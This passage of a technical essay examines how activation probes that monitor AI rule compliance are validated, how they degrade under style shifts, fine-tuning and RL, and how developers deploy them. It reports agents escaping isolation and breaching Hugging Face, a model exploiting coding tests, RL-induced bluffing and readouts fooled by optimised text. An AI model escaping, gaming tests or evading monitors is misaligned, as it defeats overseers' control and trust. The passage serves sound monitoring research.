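More cases may become available. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. To be usable for testing readouts, the logs would have to include the exact model version, the full context and ordinary runs of the same tasks.

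### Partial ways out

Mechanical checks can cover more than formats and deadlines. For example, a developer can easily compare a coding agent's claim that it ran the tests with a log of its commands. If the claim is false and the log is in the agent's own context, an honest mistake is less likely. A developer could collect thousands of such cases across different tools and tasks, and measure how well a readout transfers between them, without deciding what the agent intended. This would test readouts of false reports about recorded actions, but other kinds of dishonesty would need other labels.

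Where no program can decide whether a conversation breaks the rule, people can review the alarms and a random sample of the other conversations, but the size of that sample limits what we can conclude. In the earlier example with a million conversations, reviewers confirm 800 violations among the alarms. Suppose they also read 3,000 random conversations from the 989,210 without an alarm and find no violations. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate among those 989,210 is then 0.1%, which allows up to about 990 missed violations. So the readout may have detected as few as 45% of all violations.

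Labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are this rare. If reviewers read 100,000 random conversations, 100 of which contain violations, and wrongly mark one compliant conversation in a thousand, about half of the conversations they label as violations will be mistakes. A second independent review of every positive label would cover only about 200 conversations and catch many of these mistakes. Missed violations are harder to correct, because finding them means reviewing the negative labels too.

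Benign comparison models help identify scores that are high or low because of how a model was trained rather than because of misconduct. Haralambiev's experiment could have included a third model, trained in the same way to write a justification and then give a friendly answer. If its scores had also been far beyond the honest average, the habit of writing justifications would have explained them better than belief. Researchers can use such models to find false alarms and misleading cues without any labelled violations, but not to measure how many violations a readout misses. Someone also has to check that the models are benign.

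## What keeps a readout valid when inputs or the model change?

A readout can stop working when the inputs are of a new kind, or when further training changes the activations that familiar inputs produce. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems but have tested them mainly on readouts of harmful prompts and instructed lying. None of the experiments below measures breaches of a stated rule, so the gains may not carry over to readouts of compliance. Each remedy also adds an assumption, which can be hard to check when there are few labelled violations.

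The redesigned pooling in the Gemini study addressed one kind of new input, very long prompts. The methods in this section are meant to apply more generally.

### Varying the style of the calibration texts

A wider range of calibration texts can stop a readout from relying on style. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the score was $a + 2b$, where $a$ is +1 for deception and −1 for honesty, and $b$ describes the style of the response. With weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, a readout classifies every example with $b = a$ correctly if $w_a + w_b > 0$. If we add examples with $b = -a$, it must also satisfy $w_a - w_b > 0$. Both conditions hold only if

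$$w_a > |w_b|$$

which rules out $a + 2b$. The new examples force the readout to give more weight to deception than to style.

Kumar tried this on two Gemma 3 models, using readouts of false answers that the models gave when told to lie. One readout was calibrated on neutral text alone, and the other on neutral text plus examples in four styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic). The table gives their AUROC on four styles that were in neither calibration set.

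| Unseen style | 4B, neutral text only | 4B, varied styles | 27B, neutral text only | 27B, varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The average gain is about 0.06, and nearly all of it comes from the Shakespearean and sarcastic responses. Most of the apparent recovery that Kumar describes for the larger model came from a change of layer. Kumar measures the recovery from 0.485, the average over eight styles in an earlier test at layer 27. The later test used layer 34, where the readout calibrated on neutral text already averaged about 0.92.

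Varying the style also can't remove a cue that accompanies the label in every style. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The readouts scored these examples just as high as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar concludes that they detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it. Such a readout might help find models operating under deceptive instructions, but it would probably miss a spontaneous lie.

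The remedy relies on new inputs differing from the calibration data only in ways that the calibration data already vary. Calibrating on four writing styles gives some reason to expect good results on a fifth, but much less reason to expect them on a different kind of deception. Kumar didn't test the improved readouts on other kinds of deception.

### Asking for a classification before reading

Another remedy changes the model's input. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and told the model to answer yes or no. They then applied a readout to the last token before the answer. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at that position. They tested this method, called prompted probing, on a version of GPT-4o,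 with readouts of harmful content, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. They recommend it when the extra computation is acceptable, because it needed fewer labels and generalized well.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) examines which part of the added text helps. Its readouts detect malicious prompts, a property of the input. David and Fomin used 13 benchmarks and tested each readout on a dataset left out of its calibration. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding no text, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious prompts.

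| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the labels A and B, which have no stated meaning, performed within two points of the real ones. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the criterion. The gains were largest where the readout had been weakest. On HarmBench, the Llama readout improved from 81 to 91, while Qwen's readouts had little room to improve because they were already near the maximum.

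An average gain can hide a serious failure on one dataset. The instruction to read carefully had almost no average effect on Llama, but it improved the readout on two benchmarks and reduced its AUROC from 83 to 63 on another. David and Fomin say that prompted probing improves the ranking of cases but doesn't recalibrate the scores, so a team still has to check its threshold on new data.

One could use the same method for compliance by adding the text of the rule and asking whether the conduct breaks it. The A and B result is a reason for caution, because if a readout ranks prompts equally well with a meaningless criterion, naming a rule may not make its score depend on that rule. Naming the real classes did help David and Fomin's readouts catch more attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so the criterion had some effect. The crossed bank cases would be a suitable test because their verdicts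 change with the rule.

### Keeping the components that transfer

Prompted probing changes the activations, whereas component selection limits which parts of them the readout can use. Yoo and Skapars greatly improved the transfer of a deception readout by keeping only a few principal components, which they chose using labels from the new dataset. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on that dataset and stopped when the gain fell to 0.001 or less.

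The obvious ways of choosing components without those labels don't work well. The components that the original readout weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests that the readout relied mainly on features specific to role-playing. Choosing the components with the most variance also did much worse than the search on the two harder datasets. Even a readout built from the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the sandbagging data did worse than chance on that data. Because the readout's weights come only from the role-playing data, this could happen if a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions.

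Yoo and Skapars' label-free method depends on written descriptions. For each component, they gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-playing examples. The model described the difference and rated how well it would generalize. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating twice. This helped much more on insider-trading reports than on sandbagging, which they consider least like the calibration data.

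The added assumption is that you can tell from a description of the calibration examples which differences will persist elsewhere. That assumption seems to have been partly right for one 8-billion-parameter model and one calibration dataset.

### Declining to score unfamiliar inputs

Instead of trying to score every input correctly, a monitoring system can abstain when an activation is too far from the calibration data, and send the case to a person. A common measure of distance is

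$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average calibration activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how closely they vary together. Rachmil and colleagues' whitening detector uses a similar distance, measured from compliant cases, as evidence of a violation. Here, the distance is measured from all the calibration cases, and a large value means that the readout's measured error rates may not apply.

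Take the bank's assistant from the earlier example, where $h_1$ shows whether a caller is impatient and $h_2$ whether the caller claims to be a relative. Suppose that, in the calibration data, both entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The distance is then

$$D^2 = \frac{h_1^2 - 1.8\,h_1h_2 + h_2^2}{0.19}$$

An impatient relative, at (1, 1), has a $D^2$ of about 1. A patient relative, at (−1, 1), has a $D^2$ of 20, because the two coordinates are unusual in combination, though neither is unusual by itself. If the activations are normally distributed, only 1% of calibration cases exceed 9.2, so a system with that cutoff would abstain on the patient relative and send the case to a reviewer. The readout of $h_1$ would not have flagged this caller.

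When activations have thousands of entries, the method is less sensitive to inputs that are very unusual only in the one direction the readout uses. With 2,048 independent entries, each with standard deviation 1, $D^2$ averages 2,048, and 1% of calibration cases exceed about 2,200. If a new kind of violation lowers the readout's score by 5 standard deviations, enough to hide it, and changes nothing else, the average $D^2$ rises by only 25. The system would then abstain on about 3% of these violations.

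Measuring distance only along that direction would detect this shift but miss violations whose scores move into the normal range for compliant cases. If the readout receives only the text of the case, no distance measure can detect a change of rule.

Readouts of harmful requests probably misread some familiar inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) calibrated readouts on XSTest, a dataset whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The calibration data therefore included questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" labelled as safe. The readouts still flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from another benchmark, compared with 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos didn't measure how far these prompts were from the calibration data, so we don't know whether abstention would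 have caught them.

Abstention would probably have helped with Haralambiev's "Fanatic" model, whose average score was far beyond that of the honest examples. But if the readout abstains on 30% of this month's conversations because they are unfamiliar, reviewers have to read those, and the readout's error rates on the remaining 70% are still uncertain until someone labels a sample.

### How further training moves or removes a signal

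Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to improve its output and does not require a signal to keep its old direction. If the earlier layers start writing the signal in a new direction and the later layers adapt, the model's answers can stay the same, but a readout with fixed weights would still use the old direction.

Tsatsos gives a formula for how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds of equal size, whose centres are $d'$ standard deviations apart. If training rotates the direction between the centres by an angle $\theta$, the old readout keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

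$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $d' = 2$, the AUROC is 0.92 before the rotation, 0.89 after a rotation of 30 degrees, 0.76 after 60 degrees and 0.50 after 90 degrees. A sizable rotation can therefore make a readout's ranking only slightly less accurate.

Training can also remove the signal. If the model no longer computes the distinction between two kinds of case, their activations may become indistinguishable, and no new direction will separate them. Researchers can check for this by fitting a new readout on the changed model. If the new readout works, the signal has moved, but if it fails too, the signal may be gone or may no longer be available to a linear readout. Dingeto observed both outcomes in experiments on information stored in a model. In one experiment, existing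 readouts fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, although the information was still there. In another, newly fitted readouts also lost accuracy.

Measured losses in readout performance after fine-tuning vary widely. Tsatsos applied readouts of harmful requests from four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, unchanged to eight successors. Four of these were ordinary chat models, and four had been trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

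*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much larger losses. The study applied fixed readouts of four input properties to updated versions of two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. After quantization, only 1.9% of the tested combinations of readout, layer and update lost at least 0.05 AUROC. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% lost that much, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. The next table includes both kinds of update.

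| Property of the prompt | Median AUROC before update | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share detected at 1% false positives | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Contains personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe, on XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

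Duan calls the last readout "refusal-compliance", but it classifies prompts and doesn't measure whether a model complies. It was the most stable of the four, and Tsatsos used the same dataset, so the two studies agree better than their overall results suggest. Model updates can leave a readout of unsafe prompts nearly intact while damaging a readout of personal information.

The table also shows that a small loss of AUROC can accompany a larger practical loss. For high-stakes prompts, AUROC typically fell by 0.014, but the share detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

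Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, has had equally varied effects. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions for three concepts before and after reinforcement learning, including in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its coding tests. Every before-and-after pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, a rotation of about 8 degrees or less. By contrast, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested a fixed readout of information stated in the prompt and found that its performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model trained on a coding reward. Refitting the readout at each stage recovered about half of that loss, as performance fell only to 0.792.

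Reinforcement learning may make a readout's threshold invalid even when the readout still ranks inputs well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. Its readout distinguishes problems whose answers can be derived from the prompt from those whose answers can't, with a positive score meaning "derivable". In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, a fixed readout still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the average score for underivable problems had risen to between +2 and +13, so the original threshold of zero misclassified the typical underivable problem as derivable. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, so a higher threshold would have separated the two averages.

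Comparing directions doesn't reveal a displaced threshold. If training adds the same vector to every activation, that vector cancels out of the difference of class means, so cosine similarity can be near 1 even when the threshold is badly displaced. In Tsatsos' study, the readouts flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the models trained on written reasoning, although AUROC had barely changed.

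How well a readout transfers may also depend on the position it is taken from. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested readouts of a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Readouts from the text itself transferred with little loss, while those from the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partly. This may be a weakness of prompted probing, which reads the model just before it would answer a question. David and Fomin fitted and tested each readout on the same model, so their results can't show whether the benefit persists after the model is updated.

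Optimising a model against a readout can also make the readout unreliable, as earlier work cited by Kumar shows.

### Refitting and realignment

The most direct remedy for a changed model is to refit the readout. Duan did this in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had usually moved rather than disappeared. Refitting can take few examples. Ten labelled pairs per domain were nearly enough for Sadhu and colleagues' compliance score, though setting the threshold and testing the result required more examples.

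How much labelling a new model requires depends on what the readout measures. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model, so a team can run its old labelled prompts through the new model and fit a new readout with the same labels. Labels for a model's conduct may not carry over, because the new model may behave differently on the same prompts. The team could run transcripts of the old model's violations through the new one, but this would calibrate the readout on violations that appear in the new model's input. To test the readout on the new model's own violations, the team would need new examples, which are scarce for the reasons given in the previous section.

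Realignment avoids refitting the readout. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and finds the linear map that best converts the new activations, $x'_i$, into the old ones, $x_i$:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum_i \|A x'_i + b - x_i\|^2$$

It then applies the old readout to $Ax' + b$. In the toy bank example, if training had swapped the two entries of the activation, the map would swap them back.

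Duan tested realignment in 216 cases, 111 of which had deteriorated enough to need repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. Recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough to count, which is a fairly lenient criterion, but typical recoveries were larger. Readouts of personal information, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on wrongly matched pairs of activations made the readouts much worse, so correct pairing mattered. Dingeto also restored performance in all nine cases tested, though a rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss.

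Realignment works only if a map fitted on ordinary prompts also holds for violations. If fine-tuning changed how the model represents violations but not ordinary prompts, the map could fit the ordinary prompts almost perfectly and still fail on violations. Realignment also preserves the old readout's faults, so a readout that responded to alarming words before the update would still respond to them afterwards.

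### Shared reference examples

Realignment needs a new map for every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the $i$-th coordinate of a new case is

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}$$

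where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. If training rotates the whole space, the case and the anchors rotate together and the angles don't change. The number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors, 300 or 600 here, so the same readout also works on models whose activations have different lengths. Using it on a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, without labels.

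The readouts in the table predict whether another language model judges a model's response unsafe, whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, and which answer to a trivia question is true. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos chose the readout that had transferred best among the other models.

| Task (dataset) | Standard readout, same model | Anchored readout, same model | Anchored readout, new model |
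|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution (MATH-500) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| True answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

The anchored readout's AUROC of 0.864 on BeaverTails keeps 81% of its original advantage over chance (0.364/0.449). The average for each of the study's four kinds of task was 85 to 99%. Standard readouts can't normally be moved between independently trained models. When Bakker and Louizos moved them between a Llama and a Mistral model whose activations have the same length, the average AUROC was 0.497. Anchored readouts scored 0.82 to 0.90 in three of the four transfers between these models and 0.43 in the other.

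Anchored readouts for detecting unsafe XSTest prompts also held up better than standard ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models.

The method relies on both models arranging new cases around the anchors in a similar way, and this assumption can fail without warning. The transferred readout of correct mathematics solutions scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a readout fitted on that model scored about 0.785, so the model's activations contained a signal that the transferred readout did not capture. When the data changed along with the model, transfer scored 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but 0.651 in the other direction.

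In the less successful direction, the new examples were farther from their nearest anchors, which suggests that distance could serve as a warning. How closely two models agreed on the distances among the anchors was much less informative. Bakker and Louizos found that this agreement correlated only weakly (0.15 to 0.27) with how well readouts transferred between the models, and they conclude that it can't reliably predict whether a particular transfer will work.

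### Wider coverage or earlier warning

Training on varied styles and refitting can both widen the range over which a readout has been tested, because they add labelled examples from new conditions. Kumar's readouts have now been tested on four more styles of instructed lying, and refitting and retesting a readout on an updated model gives results for that version. These results do not establish that a readout will work on an untested style or after another update.

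Prompted probing, component selection, realignment and anchoring make a readout more likely to work under new conditions, but someone still has to test it there to show that it does. The researchers could report these gains because they had labels for the new data. Without labels, a team could not tell whether its readout was performing more like the anchored readout did on BeaverTails (0.864) or on GPT-OSS-20B (0.524).

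Abstention only makes failure easier to notice. The same is true of Duan's method for predicting which readouts an update will damage. It uses information available before the update, such as the layer and the kind of update. If a team can recheck only 30% of its readouts, the method finds up to 38 percentage points more of the serious losses than simpler ways of choosing which ones to recheck. Duan recommends using it to decide what to test first and warns against using it instead of testing.

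All of these experiments changed the inputs or the model but kept the meaning of the labels fixed. For a change of rule, the equivalent of style-varied training would be calibrating on cases where the same conduct is allowed under one rule and forbidden under another. Sadhu and colleagues fitted readouts on such cases, and those readouts had only limited success.

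## How far should a compliance claim based on a readout go?

Readout results can support claims ranging from "this detector worked on last month's chats" to "the model follows the rule". Each of the five claims below needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The readout detects violations in a named population | Error rates with upper limits, from a labelled random sample of that population at the threshold in use | A fresh sample with clearly more misses or false alarms than those limits allow |
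| The readout still detects violations after a named shift | The same test on labelled cases from the new conditions, with the readout and threshold fixed beforehand | Ranking near chance, or error rates well above the stated ones |
| The readout's verdict depends on the rule | Correct verdicts on cases where one rule allows the conduct and another forbids it | The same verdicts after someone removes or replaces the rule |
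| The detected signal helps to cause the model's decision | Changes to the signal that alter decisions as predicted, in many cases, and more than random changes of the same size do | Decisions that stay the same, or that change just as much after random changes |
| The model follows the rule in the situations the rule covers | Few violations and a known miss rate in each kind of situation, plus evidence about conduct that doesn't come from the readout | A kind of situation in which the model breaks the rule more often than claimed |

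A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. A readout can depend on the rule and still be inaccurate. It may also be accurate but use a signal that has no effect on the model's decision.

Even a claim limited to a named population requires comparing the readout with a simpler measure. On cases about European data protection law, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.863 for their compliance readout and 0.862 for a sentiment direction fitted to film reviews. The readout does detect violations in those written cases, but a measure of how negative the text sounds detects them about as well.

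A claim that an assistant generally follows a rule can be tested only if it specifies a maximum violation rate. One confirmed violation refutes "the assistant always follows the rule", but "the assistant breaks the rule in fewer than one chat in 1,000" could still be true. Supporting that second claim requires an estimate of how many violations the readout misses.

A readout can also be useful without supporting any claim about compliance. Sadhu and colleagues had models write several responses to each prompt and used the readout to pick one. On 541 prompts with formatting instructions, the chosen responses met the instructions 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones, as judged by a program. The gain disappeared when an attacker with access to the model's internals added text optimised to fool the readout, so Sadhu and colleagues recommend the method only where nobody is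 trying to fool it.

### Predicting the result in an untested domain

A team with no labels from a new domain might look at how the readout did in other domains it wasn't calibrated on. In the earlier tests, where Sadhu and colleagues left out each of eleven datasets in turn, AUROC ranged from 0.549 to 0.917, with a mean of 0.728 and a standard deviation $s$ of about 0.095.

For a twelfth dataset, the 95% prediction interval is

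$$\bar A \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n} \;=\; 0.728 \pm 2.228 \times 0.095 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac1{11}} \;\approx\; 0.728 \pm 0.22$$

or about 0.51 to 0.95. The factor 2.228 comes from the t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and it is larger than the usual 1.96 because eleven results give only a rough estimate of the spread. The same calculation puts the chance of an AUROC below 0.60 at about 11%.

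The mean itself is much less uncertain. Its 95% interval is

$$\bar A \pm \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n} \;=\; 0.728 \pm 0.064$$

or about 0.66 to 0.79. A deployment involves one particular domain, however, and that domain may be as unusual as TRIDENT's law questions, where the AUROC was 0.549. The 1 under the first square root accounts for this variation between domains, and the 1/11 accounts for uncertainty about the mean. Testing more datasets shrinks only the second term. Even with a thousand datasets, if the mean and spread stayed the same, the prediction interval would still run from about 0.54 to 0.91.

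Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread for violations and compliant cases, and the team has reset the threshold to flag 1% of compliant cases. The readout would then catch about 1% of violations at an AUROC of 0.51, 7% at 0.728 and 50% at 0.95, so a readout within this range could be worthless or quite useful. The prediction also covers only how well the readout ranks violations above compliant cases, not where to set the threshold. Sadhu and colleagues advise users to "calibrate on the family you will monitor".

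The interval's least secure assumption is that the new domain comes from the same population as the old ones. These eleven datasets are not a random sample. Seven contain harmful content, three come from the TRIDENT collection, and two are versions of Aegis. The seven harmful-content datasets alone give an interval of 0.57 to 0.86 for another dataset like them. The other four give an interval from 0.21 to above 1, the highest possible AUROC. Four results this scattered provide almost no information about a new compliance domain.

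That impossible upper limit also shows the weakness of assuming that AUROCs are roughly normally distributed. Using ranks avoids this assumption. If the twelfth result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twelve, it has a 10/12 (83%) chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first eleven. A 95% chance would require 39 earlier datasets instead of eleven.

The eleven results aren't independent either, because any two readouts share nine of their ten calibration datasets. A faulty dataset would affect all ten readouts fitted on it, so the results could agree partly because they share a fault. The true uncertainty could then be larger than the formulas give.

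### From test results to a defensible sentence

Suppose a bank's assistant answers customers by text chat and must not disclose account data before the customer passes an identity check. The assistant's instructions state this rule, and the result of the check appears in the chat. During a three-month pilot, reviewers read all 75,000 chats and found 300 violations. The bank calibrates a readout on a random half of the chats and tests it once on the other half.

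| | Chats in the test | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 150 | 138 | 12 |
| Compliant | 37,350 | 374 | 36,976 |

The readout caught 92% of the violations, missing 12 of 150, and flagged 1% of the compliant chats. If the violations are independent, the binomial upper bound on the true miss rate is about 13%. About 27% of the flagged chats were violations.

Someone preparing the audit file might be tempted to write that the readout "confirms that the assistant protects customer data". The test was of the readout, though, and it was the reviewers who found out how often the assistant broke the rule. The bank can defend this instead:

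> In English text chats from the pilot, the readout detected 92% of disclosures made before an identity check (95% lower limit 87%) and flagged 1% of compliant chats. These figures apply to version 1 of both the disclosure rule and the assistant.

In the month after the pilot, the assistant handles 50,000 chats, and reviewers confirm 184 violations among the alarms. If the miss rate is still 8%, there were about 200 violations in all. At the upper limit of 13%, there were about 210. The bank can report either figure if it states its assumption that the month's chats resemble the pilot's. Reviewers can check that assumption by reading a random sample of unflagged chats.

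The bank also replaces the rule in the instructions with one that allows the assistant to state a balance before the check. When it reruns the old transcripts with the new instructions, the readout still flags nearly all the chats that disclosed only a balance. The bank therefore can't claim that the readout applies the rule, and it has no evidence about why the assistant disclosed the data.

The bank then adds phone calls, which speech-recognition software turns into text for the assistant. The statement about the pilot's text chats is still true, but the bank must now specify "text chats" wherever it gives the 92%. The readout's error rates on calls are unknown, because customers spell out names, interrupt and answer security questions aloud, and the software makes mistakes. If reviewers found 22 violations in calls and the readout had caught all of them, the bank could again put the miss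 rate below 13%. At the pilot's rate of one violation in 250 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 5,500 calls to find that many. The estimates for new text chats may need checking too, because customers with complicated problems may be the ones who switch to the phone.

**An amended rule.** Next, the bank adds home addresses to the data that require a check. In the pilot, the assistant had disclosed an address before the check in 150 chats, which was allowed at the time. Counting these as violations raises the total from 300 to 450. If the readout treats these chats as it treats compliant ones, it flags one or two of them, and the share of violations it catches falls from 92% to about 62%. The dashboard wouldn't show this drop, because the number of alarms stays the same. The original claim still holds for version 1 of the rule. The bank must withdraw it for version 2, but it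 can measure the new rates without collecting more chats, because only some labels have changed.

When a new version of the assistant arrives, none of the error rates carry over, though the pilot's findings stay on file as statements about the old model. Running the pilot transcripts through the new model would test the readout only on the old assistant's violations, and the new assistant may commit very few of its own. If it breaks the rule in one chat in 10,000, a readout with the old error rates would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every nine violations it caught, and reviewers would need to read about 1.5 million chats to collect 150 violations for a test.

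### What developers conclude from their readouts

Google and Anthropic both make fairly narrow claims for the readouts they have developed for production use. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of safety papers from January 2026, compares the two systems. Google's Gemini readouts, described earlier, monitor only inputs. Anthropic's system uses activations from all layers and classifies input and output together for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system did well when testers attacked it, while Google noted that known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. The review points out that both systems target misuse by people, and neither tests whether the model itself is following its rules.

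OpenAI uses readouts to look for misconduct by its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A high readout score therefore starts an investigation, but the conclusion is based on other evidence.

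OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, with activation probes first and a language-model reviewer second. OpenAI tuned the probes to miss as little as possible and accepts the false alarms that result. It is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the reviewer found ten violations in that sample, the probes would have missed about 200 in all. That estimate excludes any violations the reviewer also misses.

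OpenAI replayed the July Hugging Face break-in with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents breached Hugging Face. No independent check of the replay has appeared. The replay also tested the whole system on an incident OpenAI had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the probes would respond to a new kind of misconduct. In September, the monitors caught a live escape during a training run within 15 minutes, but the probes may not have been involved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

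Developers make, or plan to make, broader claims about safety in documents called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". In 2024, Anthropic adopted a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute that likewise limits the claim to "a given application in a given environment". Under either definition, the bank would need to revise its safety case when it added the voice channel.

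OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company.

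In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it bases its wider judgements on fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Readouts contribute through monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't present them as a separate measure of alignment. OpenAI also warns that evidence from one generation of models "may no longer be sufficient for the next".

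Anthropic also extends conclusions from one model to another in its published judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This inference is reasonable if Anthropic's tests would reveal new problems in Opus 5. Two months later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

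### Only what was tested, or whatever adds up?

These documents are consistent with a strict view, on which a readout supports no claim outside its tested conditions. They are also consistent with a cumulative view, on which a weak readout still adds some support there when it agrees with independent evidence.

The prediction interval supports the strict view because its lower end is close to chance. Experience with new models also supports it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model showed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and OpenAI paused access to it.

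But taken literally, the strict view would rule out any conclusion about next month, because nobody has tested next month's chats. Its supporters have to decide which differences count as new conditions, which requires assuming what affects the readout. For the bank, a sensible version would require a new test for every new channel, rule or model, and regular samples to check for gradual change.

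The strict view can also waste information if it stops the bank from using the readout as well as from making claims about it. Suppose reviewers can read a tenth of the phone calls and choose those with the highest scores. If the readout's AUROC on calls is 0.73, and the scores are normal with equal spread, they will find about a third of the violations, compared with a tenth if they chose at random. If the AUROC is 0.51, they will do about as well as they would at random. If the readout tends to score violations lower than compliant calls, they will do worse, so they should still choose some of the calls at random.

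The cumulative view has the support of OpenAI, which says that its three approaches "provide stronger evidence of model alignment than any one can alone". How much stronger depends on whether they fail on the same cases. For two detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share of violations that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

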